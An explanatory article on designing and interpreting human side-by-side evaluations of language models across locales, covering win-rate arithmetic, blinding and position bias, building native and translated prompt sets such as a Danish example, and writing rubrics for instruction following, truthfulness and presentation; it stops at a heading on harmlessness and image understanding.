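# Human side-by-side evaluation of language models across locales: how to run one and how to read its win rates

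## What a side-by-side evaluation is and what it produces

In a side-by-side evaluation, a human reviewer reads a prompt and two language models' answers to it, then says which answer is better or calls a tie. Repeating this over hundreds or thousands of prompts measures how often people prefer one model to the other. Developers use these tests to decide whether a new model improves on its predecessor, and they often repeat them for each locale they serve. A locale is a language as people use it in a particular place, such as British English or Indian English. Apple ran a test of this kind comparing its June 2026 models with their 2025 predecessors, and published the results for four groups of locales.

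### From one prompt to a percentage

Suppose a company wants to compare its new assistant with last year's. It sends both models the same prompt, such as a request to shorten an email. A reviewer sees the two answers side by side, in random order and without model names. The reviewer judges both against a rubric, which is the company's written criteria and scales, and picks left, right or tie. Some companies also ask how strong the preference is. For the models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), Apple collected training data in which annotators rated how much better the preferred answer was on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

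Careful reviewers can disagree about the same pair of answers, so several people usually judge each pair and the company combines their verdicts. In the invented example below, three reviewers judge the answers to each prompt. The result is the verdict that at least two of them share, or a tie if all three differ.

| Prompt | Side of the new model's answer | Three reviewers' choices | Result for the new model |
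|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten an email | left | new, new, tie | win |
| Explain a phone bill | right | new, new, new | win |
| Plan meals without dairy | right | old, old, new | loss |
| Convert a recipe to metric | left | tie, tie, new | tie |
| Summarise an article | left | new, tie, new | win |
| Write a birthday message | left | old, tie, old | loss |
| Give the date of a holiday | right | tie, tie, tie | tie |
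| Complain to a landlord | right | new, new, old | win |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | right | new, old, tie | tie |
| Suggest a weekend trip | left | new, new, tie | win |

The new model wins on five prompts, ties on three and loses on two. Its win share is 50%, its tie share 30% and its loss share 20%, so its net preference (win share minus loss share) is 30 percentage points. The same results give a win rate of 50% if ties stay in the total, 65% if each tie counts as half a win, or 71% if ties are excluded.

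The result also depends on how the reviewers' choices are combined. If the company skips the majority vote and counts all 30 choices separately, the new model wins 14 (47%), ties 10 (33%) and loses 6 (20%). In 2024 Apple had several graders judge each pair and aggregated their ratings, but it didn't say what rule it used. Its published chart also shows wins, ties and losses. Over 1,393 prompts, Apple's server model won 51.5% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tied 27.4% and lost 21.1%. The example in the table has only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves a share by ten percentage points, and a test that small shouldn't be the basis for any decision.

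The main alternative is a single-sided rating, in which a reviewer scores one answer on its own, usually with a separate score for each dimension (a criterion in the rubric, such as truthfulness or presentation). Developers often collect both kinds of judgement because each captures information that the other misses. Comparisons are better at detecting small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with human ratings and preferences for the same answers, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

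A win doesn't show that an answer is good, because the better of two bad answers still wins. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, human reviewers picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both answers as containing invented content. A model judge (a language model doing the reviewer's job) picked one in 87%.

### Hidden names and random order

Evaluators hide the models' names because a label changes what people choose. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) describes experiments in which people chose between a text by a human and one by an AI model. In a rephrasing task, they preferred the AI texts 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when the experimenters wrongly labelled those texts "Human Generated". The labels were "human" and "AI" rather than product names, but a company's staff might show a similar bias if they knew which answer came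 from the model it was about to launch. Model judges need blinding too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, AI models chose the AI-written text 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64.1% of the time when the label credited a human.

Random order keeps raters' habit of favouring the first or last answer from giving one model an advantage. Suppose two models are equally good, but one judgement in ten goes to the right-hand answer regardless of content. If the new model is always on the right, it wins 55 to 45. If its side varies at random, the result is 50 to 50 on average. The careless judgements still shrink real differences, so a true lead of 60 to 40 would come out as 59 to 41.

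Among human reviewers this bias seems to be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1%, but the study could not separate the effect of recency from that of stronger models appearing second more often. Randomising the order removes this doubt. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used randomised positions, and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three model judges favoured it, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 picking it in over 60% of cases. *PARIKSHA* checked for the bias more directly by repeating a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and on average people gave consistent verdicts more than 90% of the time. This check is worth copying in a test across locales because it yields a separate figure for each language.

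An answer can reveal which model wrote it even when the model's name is hidden. Sometimes the answer contains the name, so Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from unnamed models, filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Style is much harder to filter. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five well-known chat models wrote an answer 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Among four sizes of a single model family, a closer parallel to a model and its predecessor, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Formatting explains only part of this. In a test with four open models, instructing them to answer in plain text lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%.

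Sun and colleagues found that their classifier could name the source of an answer about half the time from its first token alone (a word or piece of a word). Their results don't estimate what human reviewers notice, because the classifier had been trained on 10,000 answers from each model. But a reviewer who sees the same two models all week has only two styles to learn, and might recognise a model by an opening word it often uses. Refusals probably reveal the model more readily than ordinary answers, since models tend to decline in stock phrases.

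Model judges are clearly influenced by a model's style, even when its name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight model judges ranked answers to medical questions and, with the names hidden, placed their own model's answers 1.24 positions too high on average. Revealing the names reduced this by only 0.09, so nearly all of the favouritism came from the writing. Whether people who recognise a model's style behave the same way is an open question. An evaluator cannot remove the style without removing something users care about, but can test the blinding by asking reviewers at the end to guess which answer came from the new model. If they are right far more than half the time, the blinding failed.

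### Where paired comparison comes from

The method is about a century old, and psychologists and food scientists used it long before language models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Louis Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that a person comparing two specimens reports which impression is stronger at that moment. The verdict flips often when two specimens are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart, so the share of verdicts each one wins shows how far apart they are.

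In the simplest version of the law, where all impressions vary equally and independently, the distance between two specimens is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve corresponding to the proportion of judgements favouring the first specimen. A 50% preference puts the two specimens at the same point, and a 76% preference puts them about one unit apart. Thurstone allowed no ties. He also allowed the judgements of many people to be pooled only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

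The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. It gives each item a positive number, π, for its worth and sets the probability that item i beats item j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times in four. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula for chess players in 1929. Bradley's own interest came from taste tests, where people can say which sample they like better but have no natural scale for scoring it.

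In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. The diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons in total, which looks nearly equal, but the first taster chose diet 1 in one of ten comparisons and the second chose it in seven of ten. A win rate combined across two countries can hide the same kind of disagreement.

Comparing one new model with one predecessor only requires counting wins, ties and losses. The worth formula is useful for ranking many models when some pairs have not been compared directly.

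### Why developers ask people to compare

People who evaluate language models now face the difficulty that Thurstone faced with handwriting. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for these models, and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer scores only if it agrees with a stored correct one. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for a birthday message, because there are many ways to write a good one. Most people who read two birthday messages can still say which they would rather send.

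Comparison also needs less agreement on standards. Chiang and colleagues chose it for Chatbot Arena because a large crowd of strangers would not apply one grading scale consistently. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 1.26 million votes from the same site and found that standards also change over time. Voters could declare both answers bad, which is a verdict against an absolute standard. The study looked only at pairs of models that had not changed. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the two models hardly changed, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A company that compares this year's single-sided scores with last year's may therefore see a decline that comes from a change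 in its reviewers' standards. Having the same reviewer judge both models' answers on the same day largely avoids that problem.

The judge can also be a model, which is cheaper. Apple argued for human judges in 2024 on the grounds that human evaluation imitates practical use and had matched user experience better than some academic benchmarks graded by language models. Apple was describing its own experience as a developer and gave no figures. It did use a model judge for its writing tests, but warned that such judges can be biased by length and that GPT-4, the grader, might overrate its own answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* provides some outside support for using people. Its three model judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%, so adding more model judges would partly reproduce preferences that people do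 not share.

### Fixed prompts and live voting

Human comparison comes in two main forms. In the first, the developer writes or collects a fixed set of prompts and employs people to judge the answers. Apple's 2024 set had 1,393 prompts in 13 categories, from summarisation to mathematical reasoning, and its graders followed a detailed guideline with examples where the task called for it. A fixed set lets the developer test the next model on the same questions. But the questions can end up in a model's training data, which Apple tried to prevent by removing overlapping material.

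In the second form, users write their own prompts and vote on the answers. Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and later became LMArena, has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. It draws two new models after each vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it enters the public ranking, which is calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena also has a "Side by Side" mode, but its votes do not count towards the ranking because visitors choose the models and can see their names. The format has spread to narrower fields, and *DSArena* (2026) applies it to whole data-science reports.

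Live voting collects fresh, real requests on a scale no team of employees could match. Arena reported more than 82 million votes in 2026. But the voters share no rubric, and nobody decides in advance what they will ask about or in which language. Of the roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues had by January 2024, 77% came from conversations in English and 5% from those in Chinese, while Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each accounted for less than 2%. A developer that wants results as reliable for Danish as for English has to choose the prompts itself.

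## Building a prompt set for each locale

A win rate is an average over prompts, so what it measures depends largely on which prompts are chosen. Developers often begin with a general set in English and build the sets for other locales from it. The 13 categories in Apple's 2024 set were analytical reasoning, brainstorming, chat, classification, closed question answering (where the prompt usually includes a text that contains the answer), open question answering, coding, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), mathematical reasoning, rewriting, safety, summarisation and writing. Apple's 2025 list replaced safety with tool use, so the overall results from the two years don't measure quite the same thing. Apple didn't report how many prompts were in each category in either year.

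### How the mix of prompts shapes the result

Suppose a new model wins 50% of writing prompts against its predecessor and loses 20%, but wins only 25% of mathematics prompts and loses 35%. With the same models and reviewers, its net preference would be 22 percentage points on a set that is 80% writing and 20% mathematics, but only 2 points on a set that is 30% writing and 70% mathematics.

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) compared two small multilingual models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on hard prompts in English, German, French and Chinese, with GPT-4o as the judge. Aya won in every category except mathematics, machine learning and puzzles, where Qwen had a clear lead. Aya also did better on short prompts and Qwen on long ones. The average favoured Aya, but a company whose users mostly paste in long documents might have been better off with Qwen.

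A developer can match the proportions of prompt categories to what its users ask, which shows how much difference most users will notice. Or it can weight every category equally, which shows whether the model has improved across its whole range. For its 2024 summarisation feature, Apple took the first approach and sampled emails, messages and notifications of different types and lengths to simulate real input. Either choice is reasonable, but readers can't interpret the overall figure unless the developer publishes the proportions.

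Prompt difficulty also matters, mainly because it affects how many comparisons end in ties. If the prompts are so easy that both models answer them well, most comparisons are ties and a real improvement looks small. If the prompts are very hard, reviewers may not be able to tell which answer is right. When Apple checked a sample of the preference data it had collected for training, graders disagreed on about 20–30% of it, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure.

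The developer should judge how difficult prompts are before anyone has seen either model's answers. Choosing prompts that the old model is known to get wrong biases the comparison toward the new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 20% of prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, the new model will succeed on 80% of them and appear far better.

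### Keeping the prompts out of the training data

A model trained on a test prompt may repeat a memorized answer, so developers search their training data for overlap. For public benchmarks, Apple discarded any web document that shared a phrase of 4 to 13 words with one of 811 test sets, unless the phrase was common enough to match 1,000 times or more. Apple didn't describe how it searched for its own test prompts.

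Matching words works badly for finding translated test prompts in training data. If a Danish prompt is a translation of a published English one, the two share no run of words, so a search for the Danish text would miss the English question and its answer even if the model had learned them. A developer that translates prompts has to search for both versions.

Leaks also tend to favour the newer model, because its training data is more recent and prompts that are reused every year have had more time to spread. Staff can cause a similar problem by repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well on the test prompts. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most public multilingual benchmarks offer only one set of prompts, with none set aside for this kind of tuning. A company writing its own prompts can easily avoid this by keeping one set for development and another for the final comparison.

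### A language is not a locale

In an example Apple gave in 2025, a user in Great Britain asks a question about sport in English, and the model should use "football", which is more suitable there than "soccer". Graders judged whether each answer would sound native to a user in the locale, and could flag unnatural phrases or terms from another locale.

A prompt can test whether a model adapts to the user's locale only if it contains some clue to where the user is. "Explain the offside rule" could come from Leeds or Chicago, so neither "football" nor "soccer" would be a clear mistake in the response. British spelling, a place name or a stated location provides that clue. The script can also be part of the locale, since many people type Hindi, Urdu or Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters.

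For its 2026 comparison, Apple used a "global English evaluation set" covering countries such as the United States, Great Britain, Australia and India. The other three locale groups contain 24 languages in total. Apple listed these by language alone, so a reader can't tell whether "Spanish" covers Spain, Mexico or both. Its announcement also doesn't identify who wrote the prompts or give the number for each locale.

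### Translated, adapted and native prompts

There are three main ways to produce prompts for a new locale. The table shows what each might produce for Denmark, starting from a prompt written for American users.

| Method | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|
| US original | Write to my son's teacher and ask to move our parent-teacher conference to the week after Thanksgiving. |
| Translation | The same request in Danish, still mentioning Thanksgiving |
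| Translation and adaptation | The same request in Danish, with the autumn school holiday in place of Thanksgiving |
| Native writing | A new Danish request: write a short message on Aula, the platform Danish schools use to contact parents, saying that Alma has a fever and will miss swimming. |

Translation is the usual way to build a prompt set for each locale. Of the public benchmarks that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed, only four had material that came directly from the languages they tested, and most of the rest were translated from English. Apple moved away from translation for the automatic tests it used while developing its 2025 models. Its raters reported that translated prompts were unnatural, so native speakers wrote hundreds of prompts in each supported language. Apple still used machine translation for some safety tests, and native speakers refined the results.

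Some translations change the question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had converted into 20 European languages. In a French item, "wrong" in the moral sense became "faux", meaning factually false. A Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became metres, which made the calculation invalid. In each case, a model solved the English version but failed the translation.

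Translation errors lowered accuracy by about 6–8 percentage points, after allowing for flaws in the English originals and whether the model could answer those originals. The estimate is rough because AI models marked the errors, and even the best of them agreed only moderately with professional linguists. But Thellmann and colleagues also found that the errors mostly lowered scores without changing the ranking of the models. This is reassuring for side-by-side tests, since any faulty prompt goes to both models.

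Translating prompts may affect preferences more than it affects rankings on questions with fixed answers. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 human-written prompts for Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated them into another language and back. GPT-4o then compared answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B to the original and back-translated prompts. On the originals, Aya's win rate was 0.18 higher than Gemma's. That gap changed by 0.02 on average when Google Translate was the translator, but widened by 0.14, to 0.32, when Aya Expanse 32B was.

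That translator is a larger model from the same family as the winner, so a developer should avoid translating prompts with a model related to either one in the test. A high translation quality score doesn't rule out this effect. Meta's NLLB system scored only slightly lower than Aya but changed the gap by less than half as much. The effect may be larger or smaller in other tests, because the experiment used a model judge, two small models and text that had been translated twice.

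Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya handled odd phrasing better because it had been trained on translated text. A new model could have the same advantage over its predecessor. Apple, for example, trained its 2025 models partly on machine-translated documents, and in one stage of training raised the share of multilingual data from 8% to 30%. If a developer makes a change like that between two generations and then compares them on translated prompts, the results may overstate how much the new model has improved for people who write naturally.

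Translation can also remove useful context. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on culturally specific tasks in 14 languages. Accuracy was 36.4% when the prompts were translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the originals. Earlier research had found that models usually did better in English. A likely reason for the drop is that the original language indicated which culture the question was about.

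Adapting a translation fixes out-of-place references such as Thanksgiving and much of the awkward wording, but the request is still one that an American thought of. Some evidence suggests that adaptation helps in training. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), people compared a model trained on translated prompts with one trained on prompts modified for culture and difficulty, using 80 test prompts in German and Spanish. When they preferred the second model, their most common complaints about the first were about grammar and fluency. The experiment changed culture and difficulty together, so it can't show how much the cultural changes contributed.

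Native writing avoids these problems but makes locales harder to compare. If the Danish prompts are easier than the Thai ones, the two win rates will differ even if the model has improved equally in both languages. Native writing is also expensive, and few companies could hire writers for all 198 languages that Rajaee (2025) tested using machine translation. The paper concluded that translated tests aren't yet fully reliable but are too useful to ignore.

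For a company that serves a few dozen locales, the best compromise is probably to write most prompts natively and adapt a smaller shared set for comparisons between locales. Kreutzer and colleagues also recommend original prompts where possible. Where translation is unavoidable, they advise choosing the best translation system for the task, having people edit its output, and measuring the quality of a sample of the translations.

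### Why Apple left out mathematics and coding

Apple's locale prompt sets in 2025 used categories similar to those for US English, but left out "locale-agnostic domains like math and coding". A correct proof or working program is correct in every locale, so it is better for reviewers to focus on answers where the locale matters. Apple also tested mathematics in its supported languages with a public benchmark that needs no human reviewers.

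The US English set therefore differs from the others in content as well as language. Suppose a new model leads its predecessor by 50 percentage points in mathematics and coding and by 20 points in everything else, in every language. If all 13 categories are the same size, the model leads by 24.6 points in English and by 20 points in every other locale, where the two technical categories are missing. The whole difference comes from the choice of prompts, but a reader might conclude that the model had improved more in English.

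Mathematics can improve at a different rate from other categories. Apple reported that its most capable 2026 server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was 14% better than the standard AFM 3 Cloud at mathematics and roughly 10% better at text overall. Apple didn't say in its announcement whether the 2026 locale sets still leave out the technical categories. A developer can remove the ambiguity by publishing a second English result for only the shared categories.

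These subjects also depend partly on locale. A German user writes one and a half as 1,5 and expects an explanation in good German, with prices in euros. A model might get the sum right but explain it in clumsy German. A small set of technical prompts in each locale would reveal such problems, as long as the developer reports the results for those prompts separately.

### MENLO: adapted prompts in 47 language varieties

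The largest public example of adapted prompts comes from Meta. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, set out to measure whether answers read as if a native speaker had written them. They divided this into four dimensions:

- Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence, compared with an expert native speaker.
- Tone covers whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair.
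- Localised tone covers local expressions, politeness and cultural sensitivity.
- Localised factuality covers whether the answer is correct, complete and relevant to the place.

The design draws on the linguist Allan Bell's theory that speakers adjust their style to their audience, so each prompt had to make clear who the audience was. The team wrote templates in English with blanks for the country, nationality or holiday. In one, the user asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in a given country. In another, the user asks what a guest might have to do to help a host family prepare for a local holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the blanks.

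The finished dataset has 6,423 prompts, each with a pair of answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. It covers 47 language varieties, including four of English, two each of Spanish and Portuguese, and Hindi in both its own script and Latin letters. That is about 137 prompts per variety, or roughly 30 to 40 for each dimension, so the dataset is much better suited to studying many languages at once than to judging a model in one of them. At least three reviewers saw each pair of answers side by side in random order and scored the pair from 1 to 5.

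Agreement was high, with an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Averages for individual varieties ranged from 0.79 for Czech, Russian and European Spanish to 0.85 for Gujarati and Swahili. Agreement looks weaker by a simpler measure, as 20% of pairs of ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

In an initial pilot, the researchers rated answers for localised tone in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree with one another. They then made the prompts more specific, added concrete guidance and built a better rating tool. The share of localised-tone ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across those languages. In German and Hindi it rose from 74% to 92%, but in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. A revision can therefore improve agreement on average and still reduce it in one locale.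 Because the team changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the better prompts contributed.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested showing two answers together, but only with model judges. When eight models scored one answer at a time, their scores implied the same win, loss or tie as the human ratings in 37–45% of cases. When the models saw both answers before scoring each, agreement rose to 50–59%. Giving them three scored examples instead made little difference. The human reviewers always saw both answers, so we can't tell from this study whether people benefit in the same way.

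Even the improved model judges overestimated gains. Meta used one to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then asked people to compare the trained version with the original in ten language varieties. People preferred the trained version on 55.7% of prompts and the original on 35.2%, a net preference of about 20 points. Another Meta-trained judge gave a net preference of 60 points. Model judges were also weakest on localised factuality, which is a good reason to have local people judge prompts about local facts.

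MENLO's main limitation is that all its prompts began in English. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how speakers of that language structure a conversation, but they spent their budget on native reviewers instead. The dataset also tests how native an answer sounds, rather than how well a model summarises a report or extracts a date, so it could supplement a general prompt set but not replace one.

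### INDOPREF: a set written in one language

Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), working mainly on Indonesian, took the opposite approach in *INDOPREF*. They collected 522 prompts from fluent native speakers in ten categories: analysis, brainstorming, coding, creative writing, logic, mathematics, open questions, safety, summarisation and translation. The speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch. For summarisation and analysis, the team started from real articles and essays, and for mathematics and coding it adapted exercises from educational material and online platforms. Of all the prompts, these exercises are the most likely to appear in a model's training data.

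Five models answered every prompt. Two groups of native speakers scored the answers for relevance and fluency and chose the best one. The team then converted these judgements into 4,099 pairs. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Both figures are higher than MENLO's overall average, but they are for agreement between two groups on a different task, so they don't show that native prompts are easier to judge.

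The team also used the set to test 12 model judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often, on 74% of pairs, but no judge exceeded 61% on translation tasks. When the team wrote the judges' instructions in Indonesian instead of English, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70% to 63%, while Gemini's barely changed.

Having native speakers write the prompts doesn't guarantee a representative set. Wiyono and colleagues had only 17 reviewers, 11 of them students and nine in information technology, for Indonesian, which has more than 200 million speakers. They warn that this group may not reflect the preferences of Indonesians in general. Prompt writers can pose the same problem, since a group of mostly students will ask for help with essays more often than with pensions.

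### A worked specification for Danish

The invented specification below applies these lessons to a company testing a new general assistant against its predecessor in Denmark. Its main set has 600 prompts, but the right number depends on how small a difference the company needs to detect.

| Category | Adapted from the shared set | Written by Danes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and everyday advice | 10 | 50 | 60 |
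| Open questions, including local facts | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Summarisation | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Rewriting | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Creative writing | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Brainstorming and planning | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Extraction | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Classification | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Analytical reasoning | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Main set** | **180** | **420** | **600** |

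Another 100 prompts cover mathematics and coding, with Danish number formats and prices in kroner. The company reports the results on these separately and leaves them out of the main win rate. It keeps 100 more prompts for development.

Twelve people who live in Denmark write 35 prompts each for the main set. They differ in age, region and occupation, and base the prompts on things they have recently needed to do. They don't see the English set or use a language model. For the adapted prompts, a professional translator replaces foreign holidays, institutions and units with Danish ones, and may reject a prompt that no Dane would send.

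**Difficulty.** Two other Danish speakers label each prompt easy, medium or hard before either model answers it. The company aims for about 30% easy, 50% medium and 20% hard in every category, and asks for new prompts when a category has too few at any level.

A second native speaker reads each adapted prompt without seeing the original and marks anything that sounds translated. A bilingual checker then compares it with the English original for changes in meaning, such as the switch from distance to time in the Danish science question.

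**Overlap checks.** The company searches both models' training data for each Danish prompt and its English source, if it has one. It replaces any prompt with a match, then locks the set before generating the answers for the final test.

In a pilot, three reviewers judge answers to 50 of the development prompts. If they understood a prompt in different ways, the writers check the main set for similar wording. Disagreement about which answer is better isn't a reason to remove a prompt, because people prefer different answers to some requests.

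The company publishes the table with the results and gives separate figures for adapted and native prompts. If the new model's lead is clearly larger on the adapted prompts than on the native ones in the same categories, translation may be inflating the lead, and the native figure is the better guide to what Danish users will experience.

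## Writing the rubric: instruction following, truthfulness and presentation

Once a company has its prompts, it has to tell reviewers what "better" means. Two careful reviewers can choose opposite answers because one cares more about accuracy and the other about a clear layout. The rubric reduces this disagreement by specifying which dimensions count and how they determine the overall verdict.

Apple named instruction following, truthfulness and presentation among the key dimensions of its 2026 comparison, and added image understanding for prompts with images. Its announcement defines only image understanding. In 2024 Apple described a fuller form, which annotators used to produce preference data for training. They said which answer was better and by how much, and also graded each answer separately. They graded instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness as no issue, minor issue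 or major issue, and length as too short, just right or too verbose. Each pair of answers therefore received nine judgements, with one comparison and four grades for each answer. Apple didn't say whether the reviewers in its published comparisons used the same form, or where a minor issue becomes a major one.

The invented rubric below makes that distinction for a general assistant. It is based mostly on a mistake's consequences for the user, because reviewers can judge those more consistently than how bad the mistake feels.

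| Dimension | Question for the reviewer | Minor issue | Major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Does the answer do what the user asked, including what the request implies? | Misses a secondary constraint, such as giving four bullet points instead of three | Does a different task, or leaves the user needing to ask again |
| Truthfulness | Are the claims correct, and do they leave the right impression? | A slip that wouldn't change what the user does | An error in the main point, or one the user might act on |
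| Presentation | Do the length, layout, tone and grammar suit the request? | Runs long or reads awkwardly | The user would struggle to find or understand the answer |
| Native-sounding language | Would someone from this locale write it this way? | One odd phrase or foreign term | The wrong level of politeness, or language that reads like a translation throughout |
| Harmlessness | Could the answer hurt the user or anyone else? | Insensitive wording | Abuse, or practical help with serious harm |
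| Image understanding | Does the answer describe the image correctly? | Misses a detail the user didn't ask about | Misreads the part the question depends on |

### Instruction following

Software can check many explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a request for a table. IFEval, a public benchmark that Apple used in 2024, does this for instructions about length, format and content. Human reviewers are more useful for implied constraints. For example, a request to shorten a polite email about a meeting implies keeping the date and the polite tone, and a question in Danish implies an answer in Danish. Reviewers differ in how much they read into a request, so the rubric should list the usual implied constraints for each category of prompt.

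Grading is easier for a narrow feature than for a general assistant. The graders who checked Apple's summaries of emails, messages and notifications could compare each summary with a written list of style and formatting requirements for its type. Graders have no such list when a user asks a general assistant for advice about a difficult neighbour.

The company should also decide in advance how to treat requests that can't be met in full. If a user asks for a two-sentence summary that explains every clause of a long contract, one model might keep to two sentences and another might cover every clause, and neither has clearly failed. The company also needs a rule for refusals. Whitehouse and colleagues' rubrics for MENLO treat refusing to help when the model should have helped as a major failure, but list it under tone, while most companies would probably look for it under instruction following.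 Either dimension is fine as long as every reviewer uses the same one.

### Truthfulness

Truthfulness is easiest to judge when the prompt includes a text. Apple's summary graders could see the original and rated "groundedness", meaning whether the summary contained details that were exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate or invented. Groundedness is stricter than truth in one respect, because a detail must be in the original even if it is correct. If an email says "see you Friday", a summary that adds the date is less grounded.

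Open questions take much longer to check, because the reviewer has to look up the claims and may need expertise to understand what they find. The rubric should say how long to spend, which sources to trust and which claims to check first. It should also let reviewers mark a claim as unverified. Otherwise, a reviewer who runs out of time will probably choose "no issue", and made-up claims that are stated confidently will pass.

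The wording of the scale also matters. On the five-point scale that Whitehouse and colleagues used for local facts, the lowest level covers "obvious factual errors or made-up information", the next covers some factual mistakes, and the middle covers claims that are not entirely correct or may mislead. Whether an error is obvious depends on what the reviewer already knows. An accountant would easily spot a wrong tax deadline that most other people would miss, although the error could get any of them fined.

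Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which annotators answered the question "Which response is more truthful?" An answer that says almost nothing could win on that question. Whitehouse and colleagues guard against this by combining accuracy, local relevance and completeness in a single rating, but a low score doesn't show which of the three was the problem. A separate rating for completeness would show whether the answer was incomplete, but would require one more judgement per answer.

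### Presentation and native-sounding language

Presentation covers several qualities. Apple's summary rubric had a narrower dimension called composition, which covered grammar, punctuation, spelling and brevity. A presentation rating for general answers also has to cover layout and tone. An answer might be warm and grammatical but badly organised, so the company needs separate ratings for these qualities if it wants to know what to fix.

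Length causes the most disagreement. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes. One answer takes two sentences to suggest washing them or using a deodoriser, and the other lists seven tips, including baking soda and a night in the freezer. Some people will want the detail and others the quick answer, and neither group is wrong. The study's evaluators, two groups of crowdworkers and two model judges, disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The model judges were harsher than the crowdworkers about conciseness and gave most answers full marks for understandability.

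Length also needs a different scale, because the best rating is in the middle. If a company scored Apple's three choices as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them, a model that gave answers that were too short half the time and too long the other half would appear to be just right. It is better to report the share of answers that received each rating.

A rubric can unintentionally favor one style of formatting. The top two levels of Whitehouse and colleagues' fluency scale list bullet points as a strength, so a reviewer who follows the wording closely might mark down a good answer written in paragraphs. That preference may suit a chat app, but it would be a mistake for an assistant that reads its answers aloud.

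To judge whether language sounds native, graders can use flags, as Apple's did in 2025. Flags are quick, and developers can use a list of flagged phrases to see what to fix, but a flag doesn't show how much the problem matters. Whitehouse and colleagues used graded levels instead. Their lowest level for politeness is for answers that are far too formal or informal for the situation. Their lowest level for local facts includes answers that explain basic local knowledge to local people, such as telling a Danish parent what Aula is, even if every word is correct.

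It is hard to predict which dimensions reviewers will disagree on most. Whitehouse and colleagues report two measures of agreement. Tone scored lowest of the four dimensions on one, at 0.77 against 0.82 for fluency, but highest on the other, Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.86 against 0.82. This is probably because the tone ratings varied more, and the same level of agreement produces a higher alpha when ratings vary widely. A company should therefore read the disagreements in its own pilot before deciding which dimensions need the most examples in the guidelines. Native speakers should write those examples for each locale, because a reply that is friendly in Australia might be rude in Japan.

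### Harmlessness and image understanding

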